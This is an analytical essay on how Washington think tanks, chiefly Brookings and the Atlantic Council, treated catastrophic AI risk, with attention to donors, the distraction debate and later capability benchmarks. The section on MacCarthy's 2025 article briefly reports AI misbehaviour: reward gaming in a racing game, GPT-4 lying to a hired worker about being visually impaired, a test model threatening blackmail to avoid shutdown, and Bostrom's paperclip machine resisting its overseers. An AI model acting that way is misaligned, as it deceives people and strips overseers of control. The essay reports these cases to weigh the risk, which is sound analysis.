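CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* also addressed catastrophic misuse. It highlighted new standards for biological synthesis, which it described as the area many experts considered the most likely near-term risk from AI. In late 2023, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, gave the Senate a written statement on how to approach existential risk. Omaar argued that the first task was to understand how the danger would arise, and cited a 2020 survey that found it was no longer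 clear which scenarios experts considered most plausible. This call for better research was modest and required no specialist knowledge.

The comparison suggests that neither a broad mandate nor the need to stay useful to Congress forced think tanks to keep quiet. But it doesn't show that CSIS as an institution had made extinction a priority. Frank has since left, and the disagreement in print between two colleagues may reflect only their own strong opinions.

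### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

One respectable reason for saying little about extinction in 2023 was that the subject would crowd out problems already hurting people. Few contributors at Brookings or the Atlantic Council said this outright, but it was a common objection to the May statement. The editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper that the pause letter had cited, made a similar appeal in *Scientific American* with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

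The argument is that time and money are limited. A Senate subcommittee has time for only a few hearings on AI a year, and a think tank can pay only so many fellows. Investigators can find the victims of discrimination by software, and existing agencies already have some power to help them. Nobody knew which law would prevent extinction, as even Frank conceded. So even someone who thinks the risk of extinction is real should expect an hour of a senator's time to do more good if it is spent on discrimination.

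The companies' motives strengthen the argument. An essayist in Undark asked why the people building and profiting from AI were leading the call to worry about its existential risk. One answer was that warning about a hypothetical threat is much easier for a company than dealing with the damage its products already do. Companies could also gain from a remedy such as strict licensing, which OpenAI could satisfy more easily than a small competitor could. Politico's reporting on funders that autumn added to the suspicion. These criticisms can hold even if the risk is real. Lazar and colleagues accepted that the advances of 2023 might have made a rogue AI more likely, but they pointed out that a "global priority" ought to be among the most important and most urgent problems humanity faces.

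Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two researchers who had helped to organise the May statement, replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that the two kinds of harm have common causes. They gave the example of a health-care algorithm meant to direct help to the patients who needed it most. Its designers used past spending as a measure of need. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm unintentionally discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan argued that a powerful future system could fail in the same way, by pursuing a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. The other common cause they named was competition, which leads organisations to release systems before checking them properly.

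They therefore recommended measures that would help with both: independent audits of AI companies, public oversight of computing power and data, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety research outside industry. They also pointed out that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for AI companies. Korinek and Avital Balwit had made much the same argument in a Brookings working paper the year before.

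The reply is convincing about causes but less so about limited resources. An audit for racial bias and a test of whether a model can evade its operators need different experts, so an agency that can fund only one team has to choose between them. Brauner and Chan admitted that the work sometimes differs.

Biden's executive order covered civil rights, workers, privacy and frontier safety, so his staff didn't have to choose which to include. But MacCarthy complained that almost all its binding requirements on companies were in the national-security part, while it told agencies dealing with other harms to write voluntary standards. The law probably explains this difference, though a believer in the distraction argument could take it as proof. The Defense Production Act already let a president give orders to companies for national security, but, as Wheeler explained, the president's power to impose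 requirements extended little further. Only Congress could have imposed similar requirements to protect consumers or job applicants.

### Survey experiments on distraction

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

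Each participant saw five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. If the distraction argument holds for public opinion, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group.

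Brookings and the Atlantic Council mostly did not answer the extinction warnings of 2023. In the first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose slightly in the first experiment, but the smaller rise in the third was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

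One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. Hoes and Gilardi tested this again in the larger third experiment and found no significant effect, with a slightly positive estimate. The earlier result was probably noise, though one failure to replicate it is not conclusive.

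These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes ordinary people forget about bias. They are much weaker evidence about senators and think tanks. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee chair who schedules a hearing on one has a day less for the other. Participants also had no budget to divide, and five headlines are little exposure compared with a year of lobbying. A better test would track hearings, grants and publications from before the spring of 2023 until well after it, and check whether work on discrimination shrank as work on extinction grew. At Brookings, work on extinction did not grow much in 2023, and the scholars who worked on discrimination were still writing about it that October.

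## Donors and the research on frontier risk

By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Matsakis's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023). Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy supported much of the research on catastrophic AI risk at other Washington think tanks, including some that write for the same officials as Brookings and the Atlantic Council. The gap in the two institutions' work on catastrophic risk may therefore exist simply because no donor was paying them to fill it.

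### A think tank built with one grant

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That is about $11 million a year, roughly a tenth of Brookings' current annual income for its work across all of public policy.

Open Philanthropy's staff gave their reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. They thought officials in national security and foreign policy often cared too much about having better technology than their rivals. Superior technology doesn't prevent accidents, and pursuing it single-mindedly could make them more likely. They took this point from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that specialises in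 defence. Danzig also warned of emergent effects, and gave the First World War as an example.

This reasoning conflicts with the great-power framing, but the people Open Philanthropy backed to act on it would have fitted in well at the Atlantic Council. CSET's director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence community. His founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a former Pentagon official who worked on cyber policy and a former military appeals judge. CSET still studied accidents, publishing *AI Accidents* in July 2021, two months after the Atlantic Council's commissioners had left loss of control out of their report. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy.

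Open Philanthropy's staff also had doubts. They wrote that the benefits and risks of advanced AI were "speculative and poorly understood", so it might be too early to give officials useful advice. They worried that CSET would draw attention to AI and lead to harmful regulation. A cautious manager at Brookings could have given the same reasons for waiting. Open Philanthropy went ahead because it makes what it calls "hits-based" grants, accepting that many will fail in the hope that a few do a lot of good. A think tank that has to show its donors results within a year or two can't easily take that risk.

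Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. Both grants were for general support, though it filed them under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

### RAND and the Center for a New American Security

RAND is a better comparison for Brookings because it is an old institution that studies health and education as well as defence. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in April for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny, who had become RAND's chief executive by 2023, could decide how to spend both grants.

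In September Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, particularly biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott and Matheny were probably interested in these risks before the April grant, and the money let them do more. On 19 April Alstott sent several people a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, and claimed to have already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He could hardly have done all that with a grant made the same month. He had also worked alongside Matheny earlier, in the Biden White House.

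CNAS is closer to the Atlantic Council, since both work mainly on security and alliances. In 2020, Open Philanthropy made a grant for the work of Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher who later argued for licensing advanced AI. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists a larger grant of $5.1 million over three years in *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. This was probably the July 2022 support that Good Ventures mentions in announcing a further $8.3 million. The later grant, made in June 2025, went to a programme on AI security and stability, according to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*.

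CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) came out between those two grants. Bill Drexel, who works on competition with China, wrote it with Caleb Withers, who supported the center's initiative on AI safety and stability. They argued that officials were overlooking catastrophic risk because public debate had split between bias and discrimination on one side and human extinction on the other.

Drexel and Withers defined a catastrophic event as one that needs the highest level of state response, is at first unmanageable or badly managed, and causes great loss of life or economic damage. An existential event, in their definition, would overwhelm every state. Their examples of possible catastrophes were AI-assisted biological weapons, a financial meltdown caused by trading software, and an accidental exchange of fire between automated command systems. They sorted the sources of danger into new capabilities,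 technical failures, the integration of AI into complex systems, and the conditions in which companies and states develop it. They placed alignment and loss of control under technical failures. They expected the worst outcomes when several of these problems occurred together.

They conceded that current systems did not yet significantly change catastrophic risk in any one field, "at least not in any obvious ways". They still wanted more testing of general-purpose models, and plans for AI disasters abroad that might affect the United States.

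The report also emphasizes great-power competition. Drexel and Withers thought AI catastrophes were especially likely to start in China, because its government was pushing AI hard, handled crises badly and censored news of accidents. They warned officials not to dwell on worst cases at the expense of developing a "strategically indispensable" technology. Open Philanthropy's staff had complained in 2019 about officials who put technological superiority first, so this position would be odd if the funder were paying for conclusions. But its money could pay for a job like Withers's. The Atlantic Council had plenty of people like Drexel but nobody whose post was in AI safety.

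### A briefing book with the Future of Life Institute

Atomic scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1945, and it now works on science policy more broadly. In 2026 it worked with the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, on a series about AI and global risk. The series includes *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short FAS briefing book by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim.

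The paper describes three views of AI that officials will meet, without endorsing any of them. The first is that current systems are overrated and will stay limited. The second is that AI is powerful but "normal", and that people and institutions will adapt to it over decades. The third is that AI may become more capable than humans and escape their control. The paper uses the example of a cyberattack to show how someone with each view would respond. Sceptics would consider the danger exaggerated, while people who see AI as normal would rely on the gradual spread of better defences. Those who expect superintelligence would want radically new regulation before AI systems could run sophisticated attacks on their own.

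They also suggest that officials ask anyone proposing a policy what evidence would change their mind about a particular risk, and whether they expect that evidence to arrive before the chance to act has passed. Their recommendations, which are meant to make sense on all three views, include testing systems in the conditions in which people use them, tracking a few early signs of a jump in capabilities, and overseeing the most capable models more closely.

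The booklet doesn't recommend a pause, although the federation's partner, the Future of Life Institute, had campaigned for one. The institute also makes grants, but the booklet doesn't say whether it paid for this work. Either way, the booklet is the kind of paper a generalist could publish without taking sides on superintelligence.

### Who gives to Brookings and the Atlantic Council

Both institutions list their donors by size of gift. The Brookings Institution's *Honor Roll* (2026) covers July 2024 to June 2025, and the Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) covers calendar year 2025. The table shows the donors that matter most for AI, along with some of the governments and foundations.

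| Donor | Brookings, year to June 2025 | Atlantic Council, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $500,000–$999,999 | $500,000–$999,999 from Amazon Web Services, and $100,000–$249,999 from Amazon.com |
| Google | Not named | $250,000–$499,999 |
| Meta | $250,000–$499,999 | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Microsoft | $100,000–$249,999 | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Nvidia | Not named | $50,000–$99,999 |
| Palantir | Not named | $50,000–$99,999 |
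| OpenAI | Not named | Not named |
| Anthropic | Not named | Not named |
| Northrop Grumman | $250,000–$499,999 | $250,000–$499,999 |
| Lockheed Martin | $25,000–$49,999 | $100,000–$249,999 |
| US Department of Defense | Air Force and military colleges, $25,000–$49,999 each | $1 million or more |
| Embassy of the United Arab Emirates | Not named | $1 million or more |
| Taiwan's representative office | $250,000–$499,999 | $250,000–$499,999 |
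| Norwegian foreign ministry | $250,000–$499,999 | $500,000–$999,999 |
| Hewlett Foundation | $1 million–$1,999,999 | $500,000–$999,999 |
| Ford Foundation | $500,000–$999,999 | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Not named | $1 million or more |

A newer list from the Brookings Institution (2026), for July to December 2025, adds Google's charitable arm at $500,000 to $999,999.

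The Atlantic Council depends more on governments and defence contractors, while most of Brookings's largest donors are private foundations and individuals. This fits the subjects each institution usually covers, but it can't show whether the donors chose those subjects or were attracted by them.

The big technology companies provide a small share of each institution's revenue. Even at the top of their donation bands, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together gave Brookings less than $1.75 million, under 2 per cent of its operating revenue. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave the Council at most $2.25 million, about 3 per cent of its 2024 revenue. Neither institution needed this money to survive, but $500,000 could be a large part of one centre's budget, and the donor lists don't show which programmes received the gifts.

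Anonymous donors, twelve of whom gave at least $100,000 each, make the Brookings list harder to interpret. Brookings doesn't grant anonymity to companies, corporate foundations or governments, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't be among the twelve, but a private foundation could be.

### Open Philanthropy's money at the two institutions

Open Philanthropy's only known grant to Brookings was unrelated to AI. Good Ventures' *Brookings Institution — Work on India and China* records $100,000 in June 2015. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to learn about policy work in those countries and would get private briefings from Brookings scholars as well as their published research. The grant suggests that a donor can pay for experts' time without asking for a say in what they write.

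It was also willing to fund AI work at a generalist institute. It recommended $400,000 over two years for AI policy seminars at the Wilson Center, another broad Washington institute, according to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*. Brookings may have applied for similar support without success, or it may never have asked. If it never asked, that would count against the donor explanation, because Brookings couldn't blame donors for not funding work it hadn't sought money for.

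A few donors to Brookings may well care about catastrophic risk. The Minderoo Foundation, which helped pay for the talks with Tsinghua, gave between $1 million and $1,999,999. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving and has recommended grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Fathom, probably the non-profit of that name that promotes independent checks on AI systems, gave between $250,000 and $499,999.

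Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to The Next Web, is among the Atlantic Council's largest donors for 2025. It was not in the top band of donors in the Council's *2022 Honor roll of contributors* (2023) or *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024).

The Council's list doesn't include the purpose of the gift, which may not have been for AI. About half of the $2 billion that Coefficient expects to give in 2026 is for global health charities. Coefficient also funds biosecurity, another subject that the Council covers. If the gift did pay for AI research and the donor explanation is right, more research on catastrophic risk should follow.

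### Foundations that paid for other subjects

Several foundations have paid for work on present harms or on competition between states. In June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence warning about extinction, the Hewlett Foundation gave the Atlantic Council $252,000 to adapt its student competition, the Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge, to "trust and safety", the work of keeping abuse off online platforms. On 23 October, a week before President Biden's executive order, the foundation added $150,000 for the Digital Forensic Research Lab's work on the same subject. The second grant gave the lab's staff a financial reason to spend the following year on online abuse.

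Grants to the Council for work on AI and security could be small. In 2024 the MacArthur Foundation awarded it $30,000 for policy analysis and a public event on AI and national security (MacArthur Foundation, *Atlantic Council of the United States*). Open Philanthropy's $5.1 million grant to CNAS was about 170 times as large. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, has paid the Council to run simulations of how groups use cyber capabilities when international tensions rise.

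In April 2025 the Ford Foundation approved $1.03 million for Brookings's Foreign Policy programme. Ford's *Core support for the Foreign Policy program* calls this core support, but the money is for recommendations on the US relationship with China. A month earlier, Ford had approved $250,000 for the Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative "to advocate for policies that promote sustainable, equitable ...", according to its *Core support to the Cyber Statecraft Initiative*. This grant specifies a position as well as a subject. Maia Hamin's colleagues at the initiative may already have held that position, since support for secure open-source software is common among cybersecurity specialists, but Ford left them little room to use the money to argue against it.

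### Politico's criticism and the replies

In October 2023, Politico accused Open Philanthropy of steering Washington towards speculative risks. Besides funding think tanks, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon pays the salaries of technology specialists who work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

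Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made the distraction argument and feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, said Congress might pay attention to AI only once, so the subject it chose mattered a great deal.

Open Philanthropy had close ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance work and had investigated the CSET grant, sat on Anthropic's board. Matheny, who controlled the grants to RAND, was a trustee of another Anthropic body.

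Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, denied that money was the motive. He said the OpenAI grant was for safety research and gave Open Philanthropy no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones, which build less dangerous systems. He said many grantees did not share Open Philanthropy's concerns about catastrophe.

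The grantees mostly defended their independence. RAND said its guidelines stopped funders from influencing its analysis, and that researchers could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. CSET acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor but said CSET had complete discretion over its own projects and recommendations. It also said some of its researchers stressed the harms AI was already doing. CNAS said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from a broad range of sources for purposes that fitted its mission. Horizon said it did not screen fellows for belief in long-term risk.

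Horizon's claim is hard to assess because the evidence is mixed. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, but also that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

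Politico had good evidence that one donor paid for a large part of Washington's expertise on catastrophic risk, but less evidence that the funding changed what Congress did. Altman was asking for licences too, and Blumenthal's office said the senator made his own decisions. The think tanks' assurances don't quite answer the complaint, which was mainly about which subjects got money and staff.

The conflict-of-interest charge may be stronger now than it was in 2023. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic executives and is likely to be one of the main channels for donations from people who get rich when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Think tanks that take its grants could then be recommending rules for a company whose staff indirectly fund their research.

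### Do technology companies pay for silence?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. This weakens the simplest corporate explanation, that technology companies give to think tanks so that researchers won't alarm Congress about catastrophe. Neither Brookings nor the Atlantic Council lists OpenAI or Anthropic as a donor, but Google has supported both.

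Raji argues almost the opposite, that talk of extinction helps the leading companies by distracting Congress from bias and privacy. If so, a think tank that served its corporate donors would write more about extinction and less about bias, but Brookings wrote more about bias and less about extinction.

Meta fits the simple account better than the other companies. None of its leaders signed the statement, and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous", as Matsakis noted. A 2025 Brookings article on existential risk discloses Meta's support. Meta also gave the Atlantic Council at least $1 million in 2023, the year the Council's experts discussed Biden's order without mentioning extinction. But by 2025 Meta had cut its gift to less than $250,000, and the Council's technology programmes still had no evident work on catastrophic AI risk.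 If Meta's money had been keeping the Council quiet about that risk, one would expect the Council to address it more as the gift shrank.

Corporate donors' commercial interests offer a more plausible explanation. Cloud providers, consultancies and arms manufacturers gain when governments buy more AI, and research on how the United States can lead tends to recommend such purchases. Amazon Web Services and Accenture supported the Atlantic Council's 2021 commission, which recommended AI demonstration projects. Accenture gave the Council between $250,000 and $499,999 in 2025, and Ron Ash, who runs its federal business, signed the opening letter of the Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026). Companies could support a great-power framing for these commercial reasons without having any view on extinction. But members of Congress also wanted American leadership, so the Council might have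 chosen the same subject without corporate money.

### Four ways a donor can matter

The crudest way for a donor to influence research is to dictate its conclusions. There seems to be no public evidence of this in AI research at either institution, such as a contract clause, a draft that staff changed after a donor complained, or testimony from an author. Both institutions have policies against it. The Brookings Institution promises donors research "free of partisan ideology or political agenda", by experts who "follow the facts where they lead", and states in its publications that donations do not determine its findings. The Atlantic Council describes itself as independent and nonpartisan on its donor page, *Help shape the future*. It requires donors to leave it in control of the content and conclusions of the work they sponsor.

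These policies protect authors' conclusions but not their choice of subjects. A donor who pays for ten papers on China and none on alignment breaks no rule at either think tank. A donor who pays CSET to study AI accidents breaks no rule either.

Donors can also earmark money for a subject, and the evidence for this is much better because foundations publish the purposes of their grants. Open Philanthropy earmarked money for work on risks from advanced AI at CNAS, Hewlett for online safety at the Atlantic Council, and Ford for China at Brookings. To show that earmarks caused the difference in framing, one would also need to count each institution's papers before and after a grant. Scholars didn't need an earmark to publish a single article, since Brookings published Anton Korinek's article on loss of control in 2021 with no known grant for the subject. Earmarks seem to matter more for sustained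 work, such as the Tsinghua dialogue, which had its own outside funding and lasted for years.

Donor influence can be harder to see when staff avoid a subject without being asked, because they expect a donor to dislike it. Emails or candid interviews could reveal this, as could a pattern in what researchers leave out. Brookings's published work doesn't fit this explanation very well. Korinek criticised Facebook's algorithms, and Nicol Turner Lee writes about algorithmic discrimination. These subjects are more awkward for Meta and Amazon than hypothetical machines are, so staff who feared those donors would probably have avoided them first. Self-censorship is more likely to have affected the Atlantic Council's 2021 commission, where executives of the sponsoring companies had to approve the text. But the need to get 16 commissioners to agree could have had the same effect without any donations.

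Finally, a donor can pick people who already agree with it. Showing this takes evidence of what the researchers thought before they were funded, and there is direct evidence for Open Philanthropy. Its staff backed CSET partly because they considered Matheny "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies", and wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if he left. They also funded RAND when he was running it. Levine's remark that many grantees didn't share the funder's worries suggests that agreement wasn't a condition of every grant, but it clearly mattered for the largest one.

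When donors look for people already worried about loss of control, a generalist institution has difficulty starting work on frontier risk. If nobody there works on loss of control, it has little to show those donors, and without their money it may not be able to afford to hire someone who does. RAND escaped this problem by appointing Matheny.

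## Brookings's 2025 article on existential risk, tested against later events

On 11 July 2025 Brookings published an article on whether AI could threaten human survival. *Are AI existential risks real* accepts that highly capable AI could become very dangerous, but it describes the danger as distant and advises officials and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent problems. Because this argument depends on timing, the events of the following year are a fair test of it.

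The author appears to be Mark MacCarthy, a nonresident senior fellow at the Center for Technology Innovation. He has a doctorate in philosophy and teaches AI ethics at Georgetown University, according to Brookings's *Mark MacCarthy*, and he formerly ran the public policy division of a software trade association. In 2023 he contributed to the Brookings collection on President Biden's executive order. In 2025 he wrote about advanced AI at much greater length and conceded much more.

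### An argument about timing

MacCarthy begins with the two warnings of 2023 and notes that officials had since lost interest. Governments discussed AI safety at international meetings in 2023 and 2024 but moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. He calls this shift "all to the good" for now, because resources are limited.

He then argues that artificial general intelligence is not close, though he knew that most of the industry disagreed. He takes the opposing case from a 2024 essay by the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that models improve with more data, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more computing power. Aschenbrenner added that algorithms were becoming more efficient, and that developers could get more out of existing models by letting them reason in steps or building them into larger systems.

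People who expect sudden progress often use an analogy about filling Lake Michigan with amounts of water that double every 18 months. After 60 years the lakebed looks almost dry. After 80 years it holds 40 feet of water, and five years later the lake is full. MacCarthy replies that exponential growth in a finite system has to end, and that in AI it seemed to be ending already. He writes that the industry had apparently recognised in 2024 that "training time scaling has hit a wall", meaning that adding data, parameters and computing power in training brought ever smaller gains. Companies were turning instead to inference-time computing, which gives a trained model longer to work on each answer. He thought this brought smaller gains, and only in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where the right answers are clear in advance.

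He cited some recent disappointments. OpenAI had downgraded its GPT-5 project to GPT-4.5, a modest improvement that made up answers about 37 per cent of the time. OpenAI's latest reasoning models made up answers more often than its earlier ones. Apple researchers had reported that such models failed completely on harder versions of puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

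The experts MacCarthy quotes disagree about what current models lack. Gary Marcus thinks they need symbolic reasoning, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thinks that a system trained only on language will never approximate human intelligence. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that general intelligence requires sentience, including the ability to feel pain. Her objection supports MacCarthy's argument less than the others do, because a system could escape its operators' control without feeling anything.

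MacCarthy then accepts most of what people who fear AI believe. Once a model is generally intelligent, developers could tell it to improve itself, and it might soon far surpass them. He regards AI models as tools with no purposes of their own, but he doesn't think this makes them safe, because developers can specify a task badly. Developers rewarded one agent for points in a racing game, and it went in circles collecting them and never finished the race. To get past a test meant to keep out software, GPT-4 hired a person online and pretended to be visually impaired. In Anthropic's tests, a model sometimes threatened to expose a researcher's affair if he shut it down.

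MacCarthy considers these failures limited because he counts today's models as narrow systems, but he thinks a superintelligent system's failures would not be. He retells Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that is told to make paper clips, takes resources from everything else, and fights the people who try to stop it. He writes that building generally intelligent systems seems "extremely risky" until researchers make some progress on alignment. MacCarthy accepts this strong version of the worry, whereas Darrell West, taking questions in 2020, answered only the weak version, in which robots enslave people.

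He lacked Bostrom's urgency only because he thought the danger was far away. He saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and concluded that there was still "plenty of time". He compared worrying about existential risk now to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a remark attributed to the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

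In a note below the article, Brookings discloses that Meta is a general, unrestricted donor and says that no donation influenced the findings. MacCarthy does end his discussion of timing with LeCun's view, which he calls "probably" the best summary of the prospects for general intelligence. But LeCun was an eminent scientist who had held this view for years, and a company that wanted to play down the danger would be unlikely to have asked for the pages on alignment.

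The reasoning has a gap that was visible in 2025. Whether there is plenty of time depends on how long general AI will take compared with how long alignment will take, and MacCarthy discusses only the first, at length. The survey gives his argument little support, since a researcher who thinks scaling alone will fail may still expect success soon from scaling plus something else, and the companies were already adding other things. The Mars comparison also works poorly when several of the world's richest companies are trying to build general AI as fast as they can.

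### Did progress hit a wall?

OpenAI released GPT-5 about four weeks after the article came out. The table compares the latest result on each test with one from around that time, or from the test's launch if that was later.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 3 hours 34 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |
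| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (best model, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The GPT-5 figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even so, the horizon more than quadrupled in about seven months.

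The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score on the index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Progress therefore accelerated in the period when MacCarthy thought it was stalling.

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of very hard mathematics problems. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors in the problems between the two evaluations, but such errors can't account for most of the rise from 5 to nearly 98 per cent. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The table gives Astra's score on the standard set-up, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison.

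MacCarthy may have been right that training bigger models on more data was bringing smaller returns. These results don't rule this out, because they measure finished systems, not the stage of development that improved them. But his argument depended on those smaller returns holding back what AI could do, and AI systems kept improving anyway.

He was partly right about where models would improve. His list of fields with checkable answers included mathematics and coding, where models have improved enormously. This is less reassuring than he made it sound, because coding is a large part of both AI research and hacking. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a specialist think tank, saw a notable jump in cyber capabilities with a model released in February 2026, two months before Mythos (*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, 2026). The ARC-AGI-3 result is also some evidence against his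 claim that models have trouble with anything far from their training data.

Two of his experts have not changed their minds. In September 2026 LeCun still said that language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence, and Marcus disputed that Astra was generally intelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation didn't claim that it was. So nobody has shown that general intelligence has arrived, but most of the specific evidence that it was far off no longer holds.

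### Can agents do AI research?

MacCarthy's second factual claim was about the agents of July 2025, so reports from 2026 can't show that it was false when he made it. The evidence at the time was mixed. In November 2024 METR had published RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks. The best agents outscored human experts when both had two hours, though the humans did better when they had longer. But the day before the article appeared, METR reported a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish their work when allowed to use AI tools. MacCarthy had some grounds for calling agents glitchy, but he was wrong that there wasn't a shred of evidence.

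By September 2026, AI companies were reporting far more automation of their own research. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the work and set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Anthropic said the same month that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both companies assessed their own progress, and Anthropic used its own models to do so.

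Another sign is that AI wrote nearly all the code of two commercial AI agents, Claude Cowork and OpenAI Codex, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. Writing code for a product is the kind of work one would give a technician, though it differs from discovering how to build a better model.

Anthropic, however, found no sustained doubling in the pace of research. This is compatible with Claude's large share of the work, because research may still have to wait for computing power, for experiments to finish, or for someone to decide which results matter. If engineers spend half their time writing code and AI makes coding instant, their work as a whole goes only twice as fast.

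In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the two results and rejected both. The researchers repeated one case with an OpenAI model and got a similar outcome.

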